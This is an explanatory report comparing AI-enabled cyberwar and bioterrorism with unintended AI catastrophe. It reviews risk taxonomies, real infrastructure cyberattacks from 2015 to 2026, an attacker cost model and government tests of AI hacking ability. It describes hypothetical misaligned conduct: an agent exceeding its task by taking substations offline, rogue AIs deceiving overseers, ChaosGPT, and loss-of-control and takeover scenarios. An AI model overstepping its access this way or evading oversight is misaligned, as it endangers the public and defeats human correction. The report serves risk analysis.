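# AI-Enabled Cyberwar and Bioterrorism Compared with Unintended AI Catastrophe

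## What is being compared?

Worries about large-scale harm from artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two groups. The first is usually called misuse, in which a person, group or state intends harm and uses AI to bring it about, for example by shutting down a power grid or by making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. The second is unintended catastrophe, which is large-scale harm from AI that no human aimed at. An AI system might break down, do something its makers never asked for, or draw rival companies and governments into risks that none of them would have taken alone. Cyberwar and bioterrorism are the standard examples of misuse, and people sometimes discuss them as though they covered all the dangers of AI.

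A blackout involving AI could be intended or unintended. In the first case, a hostile government orders its hackers to cut the power to a neighbouring country's capital. An AI system helps them get into the power company's network, and they open the circuit breakers that feed the city. In the second, a manager at the same company gives an AI system the routine job of clearing a maintenance backlog before the end of the month. The system finds that the job would go faster with several substations offline, and it has the access to take them offline, so it does. If both blackouts lasted the same number of hours and left hospitals running on generators, people in the city couldn't tell which had happened.

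Both blackouts involve the same kind of computer systems. A power company runs operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment, in addition to its office IT. Many of these computers are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. An intruder in the office network can steal records or stop billing, but one who reaches the OT may be able to cut off the electricity. Power, water, health care and communications count as critical infrastructure because their failure endangers the public.

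The AI system in the second blackout is an agent, meaning it takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. The hackers may have used an agent too, or only a chatbot that answered their questions. Either way, their AI matters for its uplift, which is how much it raised their chance of success compared with the tools they would have had without it. Even a very capable model gives little uplift to a skilled military unit that could have blacked out the city anyway, but it might give a lot to a group of amateurs.

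People tend to confuse the question of what does the damage, which might be malicious software, a pathogen or a command to a breaker, with the question of whether any human intended it. Answering one does not settle the other, yet official lists combine them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. An agent that escaped its developer's control and then attacked a power grid would belong under both cyber offence and loss of control.

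### Disasters that nobody wants

An accident, in the narrow sense, is harm caused by a malfunction or a human mistake. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warn that machine learning is fragile enough to fail unpredictably and cripple the larger system it is part of. They note that it is coming into use in places such as power plants and hospitals.

In misalignment, unlike in an accident, an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not want, and it may do so very well. Chin distinguishes models that fail at something we want from models that succeed at something we do not want. A controller that misreads a sensor and trips a breaker has had an accident. The agent with the maintenance backlog was misaligned, since it did its job efficiently but used methods that its developers and users did not want.

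Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. Misalignment can cause this suddenly or gradually. In the sudden version that Chin describes, an AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and takes over. In the gradual version, society comes to depend on AI so widely that it loses its resilience, until a critical event triggers catastrophe.

But people can also cause a loss of control on purpose. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned the model into ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but got no further because it could not make workable long-term plans or hack computers. Humans could be unable to stop a more capable agent given the same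 instructions, and that loss of control would be deliberate.

The last category is structural risk, which is harm caused by the way AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or fault.

### How the main classifications draw the lines

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for paying attention to structural risk. At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents broadly, as any harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, including misalignment. They objected that both categories focus only on the last step before the harm, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved.

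In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision software therefore would not have prevented the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

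They identify a structural risk by asking how much the danger would drop if one person had behaved differently. It would drop a good deal for a typical misuse or accident, but stay about the same if the cause is structural, because somebody else would face the same pressures. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

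Cyber conflict is one of their examples. If AI strengthens attack more than defence, even a government with purely defensive aims has more reason to break into a rival's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. If the hostile government in the first of the two blackouts gave its order because it feared its neighbour was about to do the same, the blackout would still be misuse, because it was ordered. But replacing the official who gave the order might not have prevented the blackout.

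Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, sorts by accountability. It asks whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The answers form a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees of safety engineers, in which every case must end up on some branch. (Completeness alone is cheap, as Critch and Russell admit: one could also sort risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.)

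The tree has six types. The first is diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible. In the other five, one institution is mainly responsible. Its technology may have a bigger effect than it expected, as when artificial hate speech that a company made to test a filter leaks onto the internet. The effect may also be worse than expected, as when a product meant to help a great many people harms them. In the fourth type, wilful indifference, makers carry on with a profitable product without caring about the harm it does. The last two types are weaponization by criminals and weaponization by states. Critch and Russell separate these because measures that keep AI out of criminals' hands also work against states without strong AI laboratories, but do little against a state that has its own.

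*TASRA* sorts risks by what people did, so its tree has no branch for misaligned AI, which comes up mainly under "worse than expected". Hendrycks and colleagues give misaligned AI its own category. They match each of their four categories to a type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). A rogue AI might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, drift from its original goals or deceive the people who oversee it.

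Although people usually pair bioterrorism with cyberwarfare, Hendrycks and colleagues class bioterrorism as malicious use and cyberwarfare as part of the AI race. They group cyberwarfare with autonomous weapons because they see competition between militaries as what drives it. They also worry that the victim of an attack nobody can trace may retaliate against the wrong country.

Researchers can put the same event in quite different categories. In May 2010, trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off US share values in minutes, before prices recovered. *TASRA* uses this "flash crash" to illustrate diffusion of responsibility. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a preview of a "flash war" between automated militaries, while Chin treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control.

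The word "misuse" is also used inconsistently. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* applies it to catastrophes that come mainly from human decisions about AI, including cascading infrastructure failure and unrest over automated jobs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call many of these structural risks. The claim that misuse is the greater danger may therefore hold under Martin's definition but not under a narrower one.

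### Bob and his business

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, distinguishes misuse, misalignment and accident by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. She doubts that these categories help much for thinking about a specific scenario.

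Then she introduces Bob, who is considering an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. Such systems also accumulate resources and influence over the long run, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if this goes on, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles even when their owners expect a climate disaster in the distant future. Eventually the AI systems spend all the resources in the universe on many thriving 21st-century businesses, which makes the future worthless.

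The AI's values win out, which suggests misalignment. Bob knowingly chose the outcome, which sounds like misuse. The legislators or developers who let Bob decide may simply have made a mistake, which would make the outcome partly an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both a human misuser and a misaligned AI, and she regards this as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd corner case.

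How much this weakens the distinction depends on what counts as intending harm. Bob foresees the harm and accepts it, but he does not aim at it, and he would presumably be just as happy if the AI systems left the distant future alone. A government that orders a blackout does aim at the harm, since its plan fails if the lights stay on. If misuse requires aiming at the harm, Bob's case is an unintended catastrophe, close to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference. Ordered attacks still count as misuse under this definition, but a good deal of blameworthy behaviour is classed as unintended.

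That drawback may be large. One commenter on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) reads it as saying that negligence, which the commenter places between accident and misuse, could account for a substantial part of the danger, maybe most of it. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, points out that people do assign blame for accidents with products, citing the Boeing 737 MAX. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, to Boeing's rush to compete with Airbus. Someone may therefore be at fault for a catastrophe that nobody intended.

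### Means and intent

Keeping the two questions separate gives a small grid of possibilities, with the means of harm in the rows and the source of intent, if any, in the columns.

| Means of harm | A human aims at it (misuse) | Something fails (accident) | The AI system acts against its makers' wishes (misalignment) | Incentives push everyone toward it (structural risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and networks | A Russian military unit hacks the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and cuts power to over 200,000 people for several hours | A machine-learning tool in a power plant fails and cripples the plant | An agent takes substations offline to finish its maintenance job | Rival states automate retaliation, and a false alarm sets off a cyberwar |
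| Pathogens | The 2001 anthrax letters kill five people in the United States and infect 17 more | Anthrax spores escape from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and kill at least 66 people | A superintelligent AI makes a bioweapon of its own accord | States in an arms race automate bioweapons research, and a pathogen leaks |

The Ukrainian attack, the letters and the Sverdlovsk leak are real, and none of them needed modern AI. The other five cells are hypothetical. The agent in the top row is more plausible than its biological counterpart, because AI agents carried out attacks in 2026 that nobody had ordered, while the biological case comes from a scenario that Chin labels fictitious. Chin also gives a reason why the rows should differ. A cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital domain, so in theory AI could conduct one with no human involved, whereas in Chin's account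 of biological attack, a human carries it out with AI's help.

In the arms-race cell, a government might risk a leak even though no sane government wants one. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers. Military leaders might put the chance of leaking a deadly pathogen at 10 percent if they automate their bioweapons research, and the chance of losing a war at 99 percent if they don't. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may accept the 10 percent risk.

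A cause in one column can also lead to harm in another. In another of their scenarios, a commercial race leads an AI company to save money on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. If that person then released a pathogen, the attack would belong in the first column, but the events that made it possible would belong in the last.

Some catastrophes fit neither row. *TASRA* includes a story in which no one writes malware or releases a germ. Fully automated companies form a "production web" and trade mostly with one another. They serve people well at first, but over time they stop needing human customers, and they use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen before anyone can agree on how to shut them down.

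Cyberwar and bioterrorism are used as proxies for AI catastrophe in general, meaning specific dangers that stand in for it because they are nearer or easier to measure. Both are obvious candidates. Martin compares eight weapons technologies that AI might enhance and classes only these two as near-term, partly because they depend on the kind of work that software can already do. AI companies also test their models for both. Whether they are good proxies is disputed. One difficulty is that uplift measures how much AI helps a person who wants to do harm, so a test of uplift covers only the first column of the grid.

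## How much harm have cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure done so far?

Hackers have often attacked power, water, fuel and health care, but the damage has mostly been limited. They had little or no help from AI, so these attacks provide a baseline for forecasts about AI and cyberwar. In the best-documented blackouts, power was restored within about six hours. The most expensive attack, NotPetya in 2017, cost around ten billion dollars, but the damage was to office computers, many in countries far from its apparent target. Officials have linked very few deaths to any cyberattack.

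### From a break-in to a blackout

Hackers usually get into a company through its office network, where staff open email and browse the web. The OT is supposed to sit on a separate network, so the intruder has to find a way across, which takes time. The Russian hackers who cut the power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months before they opened a breaker.

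An intruder who gets across then has to understand the process. Opening a breaker from an operator's screen is fairly easy, but doing lasting damage is much harder because it depends on details such as what protects the equipment behind the breaker and what happens when the power comes back. The same Russian unit seems to have tried to do lasting damage a year later at a substation north of Kyiv. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had meant to disable the devices that protect equipment from faults, so that engineers would damage the equipment themselves when they restored the power. Mistakes in the malware spoiled the plan, and the blackout lasted about an hour.

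Dangerous plants also have separate safety controllers that shut the process down if a pressure or temperature leaves its safe range. Many add mechanical devices, such as relief valves, that hackers can't reach over a network. In 2017, intruders used malware that researchers named Triton to get into the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The tampering tripped the controllers, which shut the plant down twice, with no reported injuries. Engineers still talk about the case because the obvious reason to tamper with a safety system is to let an accident happen.

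Even then, the attacker has to keep the disruption going while people on site respond. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The power came back the same night, although the companies' control centres took months to recover fully. A utility without manual controls would have had a longer blackout.

Some targets have almost none of these obstacles. A small town's water tower may have a single controller connected directly to the internet without a password, and ruining the contents of a freezer takes no engineering knowledge. Attackers turned to such targets in 2026.

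### The best-known attacks, 2015 to 2024

| Attack | Target | Attacker | People affected | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 23 December 2015 | Three regional power distributors | Russian military intelligence (GRU), according to a US indictment | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours | No official total |
| Ukraine's grid, 17 December 2016 | A transmission substation north of Kyiv | The same GRU unit, according to the same indictment | Part of Kyiv, using about a fifth of the city's power at the time | About an hour | No official total |
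| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | Users of a Ukrainian tax program | The same GRU unit, according to the same indictment | Organisations in more than 60 countries | Days to weeks | More than $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant | An employee of a Russian defence research institute and accomplices, according to a US indictment | No reported injuries | Two emergency shutdowns of undisclosed length | No official total |
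| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | The office network of a company that carries about 45 percent of the US East Coast's fuel | DarkSide, a criminal group | Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel | Five days | A $4.4 million ransom, about half of it recovered, plus wider losses with no official total |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in May 2023 | US communications, energy, transport and water organisations | The Chinese state, according to the US and its allies | No known loss of service | At least five years inside some networks | No official total |
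| Synnovis, 3 June 2024 | A company that runs blood tests for London hospitals | Qilin, a criminal group | More than 10,000 postponed outpatient appointments, and one death | Several months | About £33 million for the company |

Some of these attributions are firmer than others. Criminals who hold data to ransom want the victim to know whom to pay, so there is little doubt about the roles of DarkSide and Qilin. The US Justice Department charged six GRU officers in 2020 over both Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya, and in 2022 it made public its charges over Triton. Those indictments are detailed, but the accused have never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. China denies being behind Volt Typhoon.

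NotPetya cost far more than the others because it spread by itself. The hackers hid it in an update to the tax program, which many companies doing business in Ukraine had installed. From there it moved through any network it could reach and made the computers unusable. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs and lost up to $300 million. NotPetya even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. It is unclear how much of this the GRU expected. If it wanted to hurt only Ukraine, most of the damage from the costliest cyberattack on record was an accidental result of deliberate misuse.

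Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline as a precaution after hackers attacked the company, though as far as investigators could tell, the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls. Drivers then made the fuel shortage worse by panic buying. A forecast based only on the damage malware can do to machinery would leave out both effects.

The table includes Volt Typhoon because of the harm it might have been preparing to do. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or a war with the United States. The zero in that row is poor evidence of what they could do, because hackers who are waiting for a war do no damage in the meantime.

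Two later attacks in Ukraine affected more people or lasted longer than the blackouts. In December 2023 hackers cut off service to about 24 million subscribers of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, many of them for days. The next month an attack on a heating company in Lviv left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather.

The Synnovis attack is the clearest case of a cyberattack officially confirmed to have contributed to a death. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said in June 2025 that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The evidence in other cases has been weaker. When a woman died in 2020 after a ransomware attack forced a Düsseldorf hospital to turn her ambulance away, German prosecutors concluded that they could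 not show the delay had killed her.

Confirmed cases probably undercount the deaths, since it is hard to prove that a particular patient would have lived without the attack. The researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared patients who were in American hospitals during ransomware attacks with similar patients at other times and at other hospitals. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, from 2016 to 2021. This covers only one group of patients in one country, but it suggests that delayed care has killed more people than damaged machinery has.

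### Water and power in the summer of 2026

The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since February 2026. On 26 and 27 July, hackers got into the controllers of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. They tried to lock operators out of the automated controls by changing settings and passwords, according to Weiss (2026), in *FBI probes suspected Iranian cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The utilities switched to manual operation, and some towns declared local emergencies or asked people to save water. Normal communication with the systems was back by midweek.

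Other states soon reported attacks. On 30 July federal agencies warned of intrusions in at least seven states, and within a week the number had risen to at least 12, as CBS News reported in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The most serious known case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where the water authority serves 300,000 customers. Water pressure dropped, and the authority told people to boil their water, the usual precaution when low pressure might let contamination in. It restored service within hours.

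The FBI said that some of the targeted water utilities had suffered pressure loss and flooding. But ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported that there were no widespread disruptions to water supplies or treatment, and officials said that drinking water remained safe.

Counts for the whole campaign exceed 100 systems, but they are uncertain because no federal rule requires a local utility to report a hack. Michael Garcia, policy director of an industry group for operational technology security, told CBS News in *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* that disclosure had depended on goodwill and that nobody knew the full impact. In the same article, Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that hackers could do worse, for instance by causing a pressure surge that bursts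 pipes and endangers hospitals. None of the utilities has reported anything like that.

In early August, federal investigators suspected hackers backed by Iran but had not formally attributed the attacks to anyone. The methods resembled those of a 2023 campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). But *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the attacks Iranian without qualification and describes them as months in the making.

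By November the US government had gone further. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in written testimony that Iran and groups it backs had attacked American critical infrastructure, including the water sector, since the war began, according to UA.News' *US Homeland Security Secretary says Iran carried out cyberattacks on infrastructure*. He was describing Iranian activity as a whole, not making a formal finding about the July campaign.

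The evidence for the British case is weaker. In August the *Telegraph* newspaper, citing unnamed sources, said that suspected Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, then confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", but he did not name the plant (Help Net Security, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). A government spokesperson told the broadcaster LBC that the wider energy system had never been at risk (*UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*).

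The British government has confirmed the incident and the plant's small size, but the four-day duration and the link to Iran come from the press. British officials had not publicly attributed the attack, according to Khaama Press' *Iranian-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant in Four-Day Cyberattack*. They did warn that dozens of similar plants might face the same risk. If the press account is right, the outage lasted much longer than either Ukrainian blackout but had no noticeable effect on Britain's electricity supply, because a national grid can easily do without one small generator.

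### The attack on supermarket refrigeration

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France. Most were supermarkets, but the victims also included small butchers and an abattoir. Food spoiled, and fires started in at least 15 places. In the same operation, the hackers attacked equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. The official account is *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), by the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber, which brings together France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and intelligence services.

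Cyberattacks on supermarket fridges in France caused food losses of several tens of millions of euros, according to *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, published by the French government's information site, Vie publique. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government called the attacks the first cyber campaign on French soil carried out purely for sabotage.

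On 9 November, France formally blamed Iran for the October attack. The Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber attributes the attack to Shahid Kaveh, an IRGC unit that it says operates under names including CyberAv3ngers. The centre bases this on several clues taken together. The attackers' servers contained traces of Farsi and had been used to survey other industrial equipment in a way typical of the unit, and a propaganda outlet tied to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October. French prosecutors have opened a judicial investigation and asked for international arrest warrants.

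None of those clues is conclusive alone, since a careful impostor could plant Farsi text. France's allies may also be less sure. Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* reports, citing a *New York Times* reporter, that American intelligence agencies had only "low confidence" that Iran was responsible, though they saw it as the leading suspect. Iran denies involvement. The French attribution is still the firmest for any of the 2026 attacks described here, because France has named a unit and its commanders and published its reasons.

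Three weeks later, early on 2 November, a similar cyberattack hit a wider area, causing refrigerators to warm up in shops from Sweden to Portugal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* reports at least nine affected countries. The Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) reports at least 11 and lists British meat suppliers and sites of the French national blood service among the victims.

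The damage in each of the other countries was smaller than in France. The Swedish chain ICA had trouble at 23 stores and had to throw food away at eight of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. Carrefour had problems in about 15 of its 700 Belgian shops. Agence France-Presse's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026), carried by the Khaleej Times, reported that the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel had secured all but about 10 percent of its installations in the three weeks after the October attack, and that some of the rest were in the shops affected in November.

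Two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed the second wave, but security researchers quickly doubted their claims. The French attribution does not cover these November attacks, which were still unattributed later in the month, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*.

### How often, and how badly

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre deals with about four "nationally significant" cyber incidents a week. Its head, Richard Horne, said in April 2026 that the number was fairly steady and that most of them now came directly or indirectly from foreign states, LBC reports. Most such incidents involve stolen data or locked computers. Attacks that interfere with a physical process are much rarer, but they are no longer years apart. Besides the attacks in the summer and autumn of 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 renewable energy sites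 in Poland during severe winter weather in late December 2025. They disabled communications and remote control at many of the sites, but power and heat supplies continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*.

Skilled hackers spent months preparing to hit three companies in the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, whereas the more recent Polish, American and French attacks each hit dozens or hundreds of small sites at nearly the same time. In the American and French cases, many of the sites had the same kind of poorly protected controller. The harm at any one site was small and usually over within days, but the total can reach tens of millions of euros, as it did in France. That total grows with the number of exposed devices more than with the attacker's skill. A federal advisory about AI-generated scripts has some bearing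 on how much AI contributed.

Future cyberattacks could do more harm than these have. A state that is not at war has good reasons to hold back, and China's Volt Typhoon intrusions look like preparation for a time when those reasons no longer apply. Iran's case is more informative, because Iran was at war and had less reason for restraint, yet Mullin told Congress that the incidents had mostly caused limited local disruption. This is some evidence of what Iran's hackers could do to American utilities in 2026, but weaker evidence of what China's could do. Russia has also been at war, and since 2022 its missiles and drones have cut off far more of Ukraine's electricity than its malware ever did.

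Ordinary failures can cause more disruption than most of these attacks. In the autumn of 2026, a fault in the US air traffic control system stopped departures across the country and disrupted thousands of flights. Around the same time, several large banks had problems with their online services. Because Iran was already suspected of the water attacks, people wondered whether the outages were sabotage. According to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, and the FBI's deputy director said there was no sign of malicious activity.

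## How does AI change the cost of attack and defence?

The Russian hackers who cut off the power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 had spent at least six months inside the networks of three companies. AI can reduce four of the demands of an operation like that. The first is skilled labour, which is expensive because few people can break into a well-run network. The second is time, since every extra week gives the company another chance to notice the intruders. The third is the specialist knowledge needed to attack physical equipment, such as how a particular model of controller stores its settings. The fourth is the work that the hackers must repeat at every company they attack.

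The main constraint depends on the attacker. A military hacking unit already has skilled staff who know the equipment, so AI would mostly let it attack more places at once. A small group of activists may have plenty of time but nobody who has programmed a controller, and AI could help them do that. AI could therefore change who attacks as well as how often.

### When an attack is worth making

A simple calculation shows how these costs fit together. Suppose an attacker goes after N similar targets. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth V to the attacker. The attacker also pays a fixed cost F once, to study the equipment and write the tools. The campaign pays when

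p × V > c + F / N

For an attack to be worthwhile, the chance of success times the value of a success, V, has to exceed the cost per target plus each target's share of the fixed cost. For a criminal, V might be a ransom. For a government, V is what it would be willing to spend to cause the disruption.

Adding targets reduces F / N but does not change c. If p × V is less than c, the attacker expects to lose money on every target, so adding targets increases the loss. If p × V is greater than c, the attacker expects a profit once N exceeds F / (p × V − c).

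In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) also argue that attackers have concentrated on widely used systems because working out how to exploit a flaw costs about the same however many people use the software. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make the "long tail" of small and unusual systems worth attacking too, because an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can afford to fail most of the time.

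The next table applies the calculation to water utilities. All its figures are hypothetical. The fixed cost is $500,000 for an attacker working by hand and $50,000 for one using AI.

| | One large utility, by hand | 5,000 small utilities, by hand | 5,000 small utilities, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a success (V) | $5,000,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 20% | 20% | 5% |
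| Expected value per target (p × V) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Cost per target (c) | $100,000 | $4,000 | $20 |
| Share of the fixed cost (F / N) | $500,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Result per target | $400,000 gain | $3,100 loss | $220 gain |
| Result for the campaign | $400,000 gain | $15.5 million loss | $1.1 million gain |

An attacker working by hand would do better to target the large utility. Attacking small ones loses money at any scale, because each takes $4,000 of skilled work and returns $1,000 on average. An attacker using AI is only a quarter as likely to succeed at each small utility, but attempts are so cheap that the campaign breaks even at about 220 utilities. If the attacker targets 5,000 utilities, about 250 attacks succeed. Those 5,000 are fewer than one in ten of the 53,000 community water systems in the United States, a total given by Corman (2026) in testimony to a House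 committee.

Most of the change comes from the lower cost per target. If AI had removed only the fixed cost, the attacker would still lose $3,000 on every small utility.

The attacker can spread the fixed cost across all the targets only if the same tools work on all of them. In this example, though, varied equipment would reduce the attacker's profit less than better protection would. If the 5,000 utilities used ten kinds of controller, and each kind required its own $50,000 of preparation, the fixed cost per target would rise from $10 to $100 and the campaign would still make money. If the utilities took their controllers off the internet and the chance of success fell to 0.4 percent, the expected value of an attempt would be $20, the same as its cost, and no campaign of any size would make a profit.

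The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but the first attacks warn other possible victims, as the French supermarket attack did in Belgium. It also ignores retaliation, which may worry a government more than any of these costs. But a hostile government may value 250 failures on the same day at much more than 250 times one failure, because of the alarm they would cause.

*America's Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes much the same argument about real utilities. The United States has about 170,000 drinking-water and wastewater systems and no national or regional control room. An attacker used to have to work through the systems one at a time, and each success might inconvenience only a few thousand people. The article calls this a tax on attackers' labour, which corresponds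 to c in the calculation.

But the utilities buy their equipment from a small group of manufacturers, so an attacker can reuse much of the same work against many of them. Between 2010 and July 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency issued 713 advisories about industrial equipment that affected the water sector, and more than half concerned products from four companies. AI agents are well suited to repetitive work on many small targets, so the article concludes that decentralisation, which used to protect the utilities, is now mostly a handicap.

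The article's main example supports this argument less than it seems to. In November 2023 the Iranian-linked group CyberAv3ngers got into a controller at a water utility near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. It had searched the internet for one model of controller and logged in with the factory password, and its other victims included a brewery and an aquatics centre. None of this required AI, and attacking the worst-protected controllers already took almost no effort per target. AI should matter more for equipment that is somewhat better protected, or that differs enough between sites that attackers have to adapt their methods.

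### What the evidence shows about costs

The best evidence that attackers are already saving effort in this way is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory that five US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, issued on 19 August. The agencies reported that hackers were using AI to write scripts for getting into Siemens controllers in the United States. The hackers looked for controllers reachable from the internet with old software or weak protection. Their main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

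The agencies said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts. The hackers started from public information about the controllers and their known flaws. AI helped them turn this material into working tools and revise the tools quickly when something failed, but it gave them no secret knowledge. This lowers the fixed cost of an attack and may also lower the cost per target.

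The agencies reported no destruction. They judged that the hackers were probably doing reconnaissance and developing their capabilities to prepare to disrupt infrastructure later. The hackers had read data from controllers and written to them, possibly to test whether they could change how a plant runs.

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, an expert on industrial technology, as saying that this was the first half of a disruptive operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". His view may be too simple, because causing lasting damage also depends on knowing what the controller operates and what protects it. Reading a controller's program would give an attacker some, but perhaps not all, of that knowledge.

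In the advisory, the agencies did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, how many sites the hackers had reached or how much time AI had saved them. They also did not attribute the activity to anyone, so the advisory is not evidence that AI played a part in the July attacks on water systems. It supports the claim that AI is making attacks on industrial equipment easier, but does not show by how much.

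Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

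AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the office computers, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

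These simulations are easier than real attacks in some important ways: the testers gave the models a foothold inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, and that its ability against well-defended ones was unknown. Many small utilities also have nobody watching their networks, so the lack of defenders in the simulations is closer to reality for them than for a bank or a national grid.

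AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling every year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or roughly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

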